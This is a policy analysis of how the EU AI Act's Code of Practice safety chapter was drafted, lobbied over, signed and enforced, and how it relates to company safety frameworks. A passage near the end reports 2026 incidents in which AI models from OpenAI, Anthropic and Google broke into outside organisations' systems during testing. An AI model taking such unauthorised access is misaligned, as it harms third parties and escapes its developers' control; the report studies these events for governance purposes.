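Partnership on AI was more enthusiastic. Large technology companies founded the nonprofit in 2016, but its partners include civil society organisations and academics, so it is not clearly on either side of a dispute between companies and campaigners. It contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, from around 1 August 2025, it wrote that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations, and it praised the drafters' efforts to respond to feedback. It was pleased that the Chapter now covered risks to fundamental rights and that some models would need external evaluation. It still wanted more detail on external evaluation, legal protection for evaluators, and clearer rules on what companies should publish in their summaries.

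Partnership on AI's claim does not prove influence, but the positive reviews are evidence against the strongest version of the campaigners' argument, that civil society's participation was a sham. At least some organisations without a place in the provider workshops thought the drafters had listened to them.

Digital-rights groups probably lost more from unequal access than AI-safety nonprofits did. Several of the chairs had backgrounds that would have helped them understand an argument about dangerous capabilities without much explanation. Digital-rights groups had fewer natural allies among the chairs, so they probably had a greater need to speak with them privately.

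### Why Reporters Without Borders left

The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) withdrew from the negotiations on 2 April 2025. It cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*.

The first reason was specific to RSF's work. RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* (2024), published before the drafting started, had called for comprehensive regulation to stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass disinformation. After three drafts, RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not have "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. He added that the organisation would not play the useful idiot, as De La Feld reported in *Key part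 of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025).

RSF announced its withdrawal three days after the last deadline for written comments. It therefore gave up little formal influence beyond its place in the remaining meetings, and the withdrawal served mainly as a public protest.

Other organisations had similar doubts but stayed. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that by continuing to engage, nonprofits allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the result, but worried that the minimum standards would fall further if nobody was there to defend them. This was a stronger reason to stay for groups that had something in the draft to protect. CDT Europe and the AI-safety nonprofits, for example, could lose the rules on external assessment, while RSF thought it had nothing in the text to lose.

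### The replies

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that the process was biased against model developers, who it said were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers. If slightly more than 30 of the almost 400 organisations were invited to the provider workshops, developers made up less than a tenth of the participants, though the chairs did not decide by counting votes.

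Companies were outnumbered in the plenary, but this mattered less than it would have in a vote because the chairs did not have to follow the majority. The main exception was Slido, where popular questions went to the top of the list, but providers could also ask the chairs their own questions in the workshops. A company with few supporters in the plenary could still have had more of the chairs' time than any nonprofit.

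A second reply is that the AI Office did not have to include nonprofits at all. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Office chose to include civil society and gave providers direct access in exchange. Farrell's account of the law is fair, and Pour Demain itself had no place in the workshops. However, the Act did not require separate workshops for providers either.

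There was also a practical reason to talk to companies privately. They run the evaluations, know what these cost, and have security details that they would not share on a call with hundreds of people. The chairs' decision to drop Measure 13.8 depended on predicting how company lawyers would react to it, which people inside companies are well placed to do. According to Hello Partner, a marketing industry publication, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that the company welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry.

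This argument justifies private workshops, but not failing to send out minutes, because the AI Office could have removed trade secrets from them first. It also doesn't explain why civil society didn't get its own workshop until after the third draft. Nonprofits had practical knowledge too, including of how models had harmed people after release, which companies may not be the first to notice.

Even with equal invitations, some inequality would have remained. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it hard to take part because it moved quickly and required technical knowledge. The London think tank suggested that the AI Office work with the Code's drafters on a public report about the process, covering questions such as which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very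 powerful companies.

### From access to influence

Regular private meetings gave companies more chances to persuade the chairs, but without the minutes outsiders cannot tell how often they succeeded.

The campaign groups' best documentary evidence is that Google and Microsoft sent papers to national governments asking, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it optional. A specific request followed by a matching change is much better evidence than a list of meetings. But it points to lobbying through governments, which had their own contact with the chairs, so opening the provider workshops to everyone would not have stopped such lobbying.

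The investigation also covers the whole Code, and companies fought harder over some parts than others. An anonymous source at an AI governance nonprofit told the groups that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. Evidence that companies weakened the copyright rules therefore shows little about whether they weakened the Chapter.

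Better access did not get companies everything they wanted. On the day of publication, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden" on providers. But it would have had reason to complain about almost any binding commitments, so its dissatisfaction is only weak evidence that companies lost.

Companies also had power outside the meetings because they could refuse to sign the Code. Nonprofits could withhold only their approval, so even a seat in every provider workshop would not have given them comparable power. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, and thought the drafters would concede just enough to get them. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed a similar fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure"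 to shrink the Code to win more signatures.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission was overestimating companies' threat not to sign. Companies would have to comply with the AI Act either way, and the Commission could approve the Code without their signatures, perhaps in a stricter version. In their view, companies could use the threat only because some people in the EU judged the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it.

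## The case that the Code asked too much of companies, and who signed it

Many companies complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, would cost too much to follow, arrived late, and set safety practices in writing while the science was still unsettled. Most of the large developers that complained signed the Code anyway.

### What companies objected to

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Eight days earlier, CCIA Europe had complained that key measures exceeded the Act's "agreed scope and objectives".

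This argument is serious because the European Parliament and national governments negotiated the AI Act, whereas appointed experts wrote the Code. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require any outside testing, so a company could reasonably conclude that it could choose whether to use outside testers. The drafters gave a similar reason for not making companies publish their Frameworks and Model Reports in full.

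On the other hand, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and somebody has to say what that means. A code that only repeated the article would have been useless to companies that wanted guidance. CCIA Europe called the Act "badly in need of clear guidance" and the safety measures "overly prescriptive" in the same statement. A company can consistently want to know when it has done enough without wanting to do more, but it is hard to write a text that is both precise and undemanding.

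The objection about cost is weakest for a company like Google, which can afford to evaluate its models. It is stronger for a smaller developer whose model has only just passed the compute threshold, because that developer faces the same ten Commitments. The chairs' request to limit the number of providers shows that they partly agreed.

Companies also doubted that they could meet some of the requirements. In February 2025, Kaplan said that the Code would impose "unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements". Methods for testing advanced models change quickly, so a company that promises to run a particular test may have to keep running it after researchers have found a better one. But this criticism applies more to the second draft, which included KPIs, than to the final text.

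The complaint about lateness is the easiest to verify. Companies had 23 days between the Code's publication and the start of their duties. When the Code came out, the Commission had still not published its guidelines on which models and companies the rules covered, and CCIA Europe said that companies were "left in the dark". The guidelines followed on 18 July. But the Commission could not enforce the duties until a year after they began, and its *General FAQ* acknowledged that signatories might need time to carry out some measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

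### Objections to the Chapter and objections on copyright

These complaints were often about the whole Code, and companies were more specific about copyright than about safety. CCIA Europe said that the copyright section had "worsened" and objected to its mechanisms for handling complaints, its requirements for search engines, and its vague processes for developing new ways for rightsholders to opt out. It thought the safety measures had become clearer, and gave external evaluation as its only example of a disproportionate one.

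Google was less clear about which chapter it meant. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign, but he was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. He wrote that these "could chill European model development and deployment". The first concern is about copyright, but the other two could apply to the Chapter, because signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report with details of how a model works and why they consider it safe.

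xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, drew the sharpest line. It announced on 31 July that it supported AI safety and would sign the Chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly overreach.

Microsoft said less in public. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. It had privately sent national governments a paper with the same wording on discrimination as Google's.

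This suggests that the Chapter was not the main cause of the industry's anger. An anonymous source at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory much the same in April. But companies did not say everything they wanted in public. A company that opposed outside testing had good reason to complain about copyright instead, since few voters will sympathise with a developer that doesn't want its model checked for dangerous capabilities.

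### Political pressure from February to July 2025

The political climate changed while the chairs were writing the third draft. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That month, Walker called the Code a step in the wrong direction.

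The third draft came out on 11 March with fewer Commitments and no KPIs. The chairs gave their own reasons for removing the KPIs, and nobody at the Paris summit is known to have asked for those particular changes. The summit may still have made the Commission keener on a lighter Code without anyone instructing the chairs.

In April, the US government's Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form, Bloomberg reported on 25 April. A spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received the letter. Judging by public accounts, the objection was to the Code in general, so it is poor evidence that the US government changed any particular clause of the Chapter.

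The Act's deadline of 2 May passed a week later without a final text. Drafting was already behind schedule by March, before the US letter, so the letter can explain at most part of the delay. The delay gave companies and governments more time to lobby.

On 3 July, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, ruling out a grace period or a pause as well. The Code came out on 10 July.

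Two weeks later, Kaplan cited the letter to defend Meta's refusal to sign the Code. The letter gave him little support, because the company heads had asked for more time to comply with the Act as a whole, not for changes to the Chapter.

The campaign for delay later succeeded for the rules on high-risk systems, but not for those on general-purpose models. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

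The US government continued to object after the Code appeared. When the Commission released the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the US accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

### What companies could gain by refusing to sign

Companies had leverage over the chairs because the Commission wanted the Code to be the normal way to comply with Article 55. If the largest developers had not signed, the Code would have been a public failure, and the AI Office would have had to work out with each company separately what compliance meant.

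This leverage was greatest before publication, while the chairs could still edit the text. During that time, a company had a reason to sound less willing to sign than it was, because a company that is easily satisfied has little to bargain with. After publication, it could only accept or refuse the text. Complaints from the spring of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what companies could accept.

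Companies gained only limited leverage from threatening not to sign, mainly because a company that refused would still be bound by Article 55 and would not know what other evidence of compliance the AI Office would accept. The Commission made refusal even less attractive in its July 2025 guidelines. It warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and suggested that they compare their own measures with those in the Code.

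Companies also struggled to act together. OpenAI announced on 11 July, one day after publication, that it intended to sign. Mistral AI also committed early, and Anthropic followed on 21 July. Each announcement made the Code look more viable, so a refusal by the next company would have damaged it less.

Companies could sign the Code's chapters separately, which reduced their leverage over the safety chapter in particular. A company that rejected the copyright rules could still accept the safety rules, as xAI did. If the Code had been a single document, xAI might not have signed the safety rules because of a dispute unrelated to safety.

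### Who signed

The first list had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews. On the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the list had 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026, with xAI listed separately for the Chapter:

- **Large US developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

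In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Eight of them, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, later disappeared from the list, and AI Studio Delta joined it. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so their departure makes little difference to the safety chapter.

The number of signatories exaggerates the Chapter's reach because companies without a systemic-risk model can sign it too. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is more useful, stating that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the Code.

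Meta is the best-known company that did not sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either, and nor did Apple, even though the AI Office gave it privileged access to the drafting by inviting it to the provider workshops. Apple did not necessarily object to the Chapter, as it may not have thought it needed to sign.

### Do the signatures match the complaints?

Only in part. Among the large developers, complaining about the Code was a poor predictor of refusing it:

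| Company | What it had said or done | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Criticised the drafts publicly and lobbied governments; still had concerns when it signed | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | Lobbied governments; welcomed the AI Office's contact with industry | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | Its chief executive backed a two-year pause of the AI Act | Signed in full |
| xAI | Objected to the copyright rules and other non-safety provisions | Signed the Chapter only |
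| Meta | Called the requirements unworkable, then said the Code went beyond the Act | Refused |

xAI's decision fits its stated reasons almost perfectly. It is also good evidence that a company could find the copyright rules intolerable and the Chapter acceptable, which supports the view that copyright was the harder fight.

Meta's refusal to sign is harder to interpret. It could have signed the Chapter alone, as xAI did, so copyright cannot be the whole explanation. But Kaplan's statement did not identify a clause of the Chapter that Meta could not accept. Meta may have objected to outside testing or to the cost. It may also have objected to any code that added detail to the Act, in which case no realistic edit to the Chapter would have persuaded it to sign.

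Google is the most interesting case for the question of influence because it complained for months and then signed everything. Its signature fits three explanations. Google may have got enough of what it wanted, since Walker said the final Code was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early versions. It might have signed regardless, because the alternative was to prove compliance alone to a regulator that had written a guidebook for everyone else. Or it may have found the Chapter easy to accept because it resembled what the company was already doing.

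CCIA Europe's argument that signatories were "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories" also did not convince its members Amazon and Google, which both signed the Code about three weeks later.

### What signing has meant since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not compel companies to act. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed a company's risk assessments and suggested improvements. The Commission planned to continue these after 2 August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough. Signatories also have their own taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss what the Chapter means and how to apply the Code consistently.

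The Commission has formal powers to demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* puts the maximum fine for OpenAI at slightly under €400 million, based on the company's 2025 figures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a company's information is inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model and request access to it, including to source code.

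The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. He noted that the document was not simple, despite its title, "Simple request for information", and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia.

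Press reports put the number of recipients at more than 30. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, and the set sent to more than 30 companies was about copyright and training data, so the figure is weak evidence about the Chapter. Those companies had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office apparently chose them for these reasons, regardless of whether they had signed.

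The other set, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, the AI Office asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These first questions included external evaluation, the part of the Chapter that CCIA Europe had singled out as disproportionate.

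OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the full Code, but they have still faced questions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's September report that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a test. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, on the eve of enforcement, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the Code.

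OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices.

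These cases have revived the argument about whether the rules go beyond the Act. The incidents happened during testing, which some lawyers told Euronews the Act doesn't cover because it exempts research. Signatories, however, have promised in the Chapter to assess and secure models before release. If the lawyers are right, signatories have commitments on unreleased models that the Act does not impose on other companies, which is close to the disadvantage that CCIA Europe predicted. The disadvantage would still be limited, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaking a promise in the Code.

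Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not explicitly say this, while the Chapter does require outside testing in some cases. Virkkunen may have been speaking loosely, but her remark suggests that the difference between the Code and the Act may be shrinking in practice. If the AI Office reads the Act the same way, Meta will have gained little by refusing to sign, and companies were right to worry that a voluntary text would become the standard for everyone.

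Virkkunen also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office as required, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation was possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened one, although Euronews had written in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the Act or restricted any such model.

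US pressure may be one reason for caution. ZDFheute reported in October that an EU official had told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the US affects enforcement, and that bans on models were not under discussion in Brussels. The EU's cybersecurity agency had already waited months for access to test leading models because the US had temporarily stopped exports.

Several of the nonprofits that had argued for a stronger Chapter in 2025 have since turned to enforcement. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full, with evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties still depend on the companies' own declarations.

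## How much of the Chapter came from companies' own safety frameworks and nonprofit research

The chairs acknowledged borrowing from companies in an explainer they published with the third draft in March 2025. *Civil society's urgent warning* quotes the explainer's aim to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting the kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The explainer cited nine examples, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

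Companies also took credit. When announcing that it would sign, Anthropic wrote that the Frameworks in the Code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* called the company's safety work "instrumental" in informing a Code "based on industry best practices". These claims are weak evidence because a signatory benefits from appearing to have invented the code it signed. The chairs' explainer is much better evidence because it dates from the drafting and names particular documents. But the chairs wanted companies to sign, so they also had a reason to make the text sound familiar.

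The Chapter has the same basic structure as the company policies, but it seems to do more than codify existing practice. On most points it requires more than the leading companies had promised, and many other companies had promised much less.

### How a developer safety framework works

A developer safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do if its models become dangerous. The company first describes a worrying capability, called a capability threshold, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for signs of that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply safeguards it chose in advance, and if it can't, it must hold the model back or stop developing it.

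Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) that capability is a proxy for risk. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm people will do with it.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an example of how the steps fit together. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that evaluates models. Suppose a model could help somebody build a bioweapon. Its developer would have to keep users from getting this help and keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would not release the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing models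 with similar capabilities until its security improved.

The three best-known frameworks applied this idea differently during the drafting:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy**, in its October 2024 version, had thresholds for helping people to make weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. A model that crossed one needed a stricter "AI Safety Level" of protection.
- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.
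- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework**, which the company updated in February 2025, had "Critical Capability Levels". The company used early warning tests to detect that a model was getting close to one.

According to Pistillo's review, researchers had already criticized these policies for being too vague, covering too few risks, and being hard for outsiders to check. For example, experts could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Anthropic had not finished defining the thresholds for its next level of safeguards. OpenAI's framework, written when GPT-4 was its latest public model, did not cover scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims.

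### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. METR explained the general idea a week later, but it had already been consulting several parties about it. OpenAI now credits METR with introducing the proposal first. Company practice and nonprofit research are therefore hard to separate at the beginning, since a nonprofit developed the idea while a company was preparing to adopt it.

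METR thought that a good policy needed five components, and each has a counterpart in the final Chapter:

| METR's component in 2023 | What it meant | Counterpart in the Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) |
| Protections | Which safeguards the company needs | Safety and security mitigations (Commitments 5 and 6) |
| Evaluation | How to catch early warning signs | Risk analysis (Commitment 3) |
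| Response | Whether the company is prepared to pause | The decision to proceed (Measure 4.2) |
| Accountability | How others can check that the company keeps its promises | Model Reports and internal responsibility (Commitments 7 and 8) |

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and hoped that companies would test methods that regulators could later use. It did not want governments simply to copy the companies' policies, and it predicted that outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

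In October 2023 the UK's technology department published a list of best practices for companies. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, called it the most detailed guidance from an authoritative source at the time. IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with the list and found the policy commendable but in need of improvement. The department recommended, among other things, that thresholds be testable enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached them.

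The idea spread further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months before the AI Office opened the drafting of the Code. The UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In a separate declaration, the EU and 27 countries said they would work on defining such thresholds, so the EU had endorsed the general approach before the chairs started writing.

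The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, closely resembled the Seoul promise: companies would identify tiers at which the risk would be unacceptable without appropriate mitigations. Pistillo described the contents of the required Framework as "essentially, the core elements" of the company policies. The similar wording and the timing make the Seoul commitments a likely source, although the companies had based those commitments on earlier policies.

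The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025, between the second and third drafts, to publish their frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, records that more organisations had joined by 7 February. Of the nine frameworks in the chairs' explainer, Cohere's dated from that month, and xAI's was a draft from 20 February. The chairs were right that many companies had frameworks, but some had hardly had time to use them. Companies that published in February could have read two drafts of the Code first, so a resemblance between their frameworks and the third draft may not mean that the chairs copied them.

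### Where the main elements came from

The table compares eight elements of the final Chapter with earlier work. If an element appeared in earlier work, the chairs could have borrowed it, but this doesn't show that they did.

| Element | Earlier company practice | Nonprofit, academic or government work | Final Measure | Does the Code require more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Anthropic's thresholds, OpenAI's risk levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels | METR's "limits"; UK guidance on testable thresholds | 4.1 | Yes: measurable tiers for every specified risk, including one the model has not reached |
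| Safety margin | Google DeepMind's early warning tests | METR's call for early warning signs | 4.1 | Yes: the margin must also allow for safeguards failing |
| Forecasts of when models will reach tiers | Anthropic's informal forecasts between rounds of testing | Pistillo supported forecasts, but after they were in the second draft | 1.1 | Yes: estimates with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
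| Elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities in tests) | OpenAI's tests of "worst known case" models | METR counted better prompting, tools and fine-tuning as ways of scaling up a model | 3.2 and 7.3 | Yes: companies must report their methods and give the AI Office samples |
| Rule on proceeding | Anthropic's promise to pause or delay; OpenAI's limits on release and development | METR's "response" | 4.2 | Partly: the promise is similar but covers more risks |
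| Model Reports | System cards; Anthropic's internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | 7.1 to 7.7 | Yes: an unredacted report to a regulator, with updates |
| Model specifications | OpenAI's public Model Spec | No clear source | 7.1 | Yes for most companies, which had no equivalent |
| Responsibility for risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | METR's "accountability"; ordinary corporate risk management | 8.1 | Yes: defined roles at every level of the company |

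The forecasts are among the less familiar requirements. Under Measure 1.1, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can use surveys or forecasts produced with other companies. Anthropic made informal forecasts for a narrower purpose, to judge how likely further training and better elicitation were to improve a model's test results before the next round of tests.

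Model specifications have the clearest link to a single company. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Measure 7.1 requires a similar description in the Model Report, including how the model should prioritise conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation). The Chapter notes that such a document is "often known as a 'model specification'". But the chairs could have taken the idea from OpenAI's public document without OpenAI lobbying for it.

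The requirements for Model Reports go furthest beyond what companies already did. Many companies published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and test results, but they decided what to include. Measure 7.3 requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results independently. The company must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are on with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

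Critics of the company frameworks probably influenced some other requirements. In 2024 SaferAI recommended that companies clarify the scenarios in which their models could cause harm, and other researchers wanted companies to trace the steps from a capability to a catastrophe. The second draft included both ideas, and Pistillo wrote that it "appears to echo these suggestions". In the final text, Measure 2.2 requires companies to develop scenarios for every risk they identify. However, the chairs did not credit SaferAI, and scenarios are common in risk management generally.

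### Measures 4.1 and 4.2 against Anthropic's policy

Comparing the Chapter with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a demanding test of whether the Chapter added anything, because Anthropic had been working on its policy for longer than any other company. The comparison uses the October 2024 version, which the chairs cited in their explainer and which was in force in early 2025.

Measure 4.1 requires companies to set risk tiers for each systemic risk. They can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic had a threshold for these weapons, and its threshold for automated AI research covered part of what the Code calls loss of control. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, though it had promised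 to keep studying them, and none for manipulation. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to add at least two sets of tiers.

The tiers must also be measurable. Anthropic's weapons threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. Anthropic tested for this, but someone still had to decide how much help was significant. Measure 4.1 does not specify how precise measurements must be, so a company could argue that this kind of threshold already counts as measurable.

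The Code requires at least one tier to be above the model's current level. Anthropic met this requirement for weapons in early 2025 because it had not yet concluded that any of its models had reached the threshold, but it was still working on the thresholds for the next level. If a model reaches a company's highest tier, the company must write a new one above it.

The company must then explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Anthropic justified its thresholds one at a time, but a model could stay below each of them and still pose a worrying combination of risks. The requirement to assess overall risk covers this possibility.

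Measure 4.1 also requires companies to leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests miss some of its abilities, or people get around the safeguards. Anthropic had considered the first two problems in its testing rules. The Chapter sets no minimum size for the margin, so Anthropic could have kept its own method if it explained why the method was adequate.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Anthropic's policy had much the same sequence. In 2023 the company called its commitment to pause scaling or delay release "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

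The main difference is that Measure 4.2 has no exception for when a competitor is less careful. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and was creating a serious risk for the world. METR had suggested this kind of flexibility in 2023, so that careful companies would not slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. It wanted any company that used the exception to admit that its scaling was no longer safe.

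In this comparison, the Code took its method from policies like Anthropic's, but it added to the risks companies must cover and removed a way for them to avoid their commitments. It left the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company.

The chairs had considered limiting that discretion. In the second draft, they asked companies to define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". This would have answered the complaint that outsiders could not compare company frameworks. The final text of Measure 4.1 omits this request, so two companies can put similar models in different tiers. The change suited companies that wanted to keep their own thresholds, but there was also a scientific reason for caution. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts did not agree on what measures companies should take when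 a model breaches a threshold, which would have made it hard for the chairs to write common safeguards for every tier.

### How common the practices were

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, a 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether the Code described existing practice. They searched companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each Measure under the third draft's 16 safety Commitments. The documents came from more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

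For most of the Measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the drafters invented unworkable requirements, since several competing companies had already written about doing something similar.

The count is much weaker evidence that companies already met the requirements. Five companies out of more than a dozen would be a minority, and a passage can be relevant to a Measure without promising everything in it. For example, a company might write that it consults outside experts, while the Measure requires qualified independent experts in particular circumstances. The researchers also relied on what companies wrote, and companies may have done more or less than that. They said their study did not assess legal compliance or take a position on what the Code should contain. They used the third draft, so their count doesn't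 apply directly to the final text.

Practice varied even among the best-known developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared eight companies and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai was one of the 16 companies that had promised in Seoul, when it was called Zhipu, to publish a framework.

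The five frameworks also differed in how well they explained their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds and that Google DeepMind had given few details of how it chose its own. Measure 4.1 requires a justification, so both companies would have had to explain more than they had.

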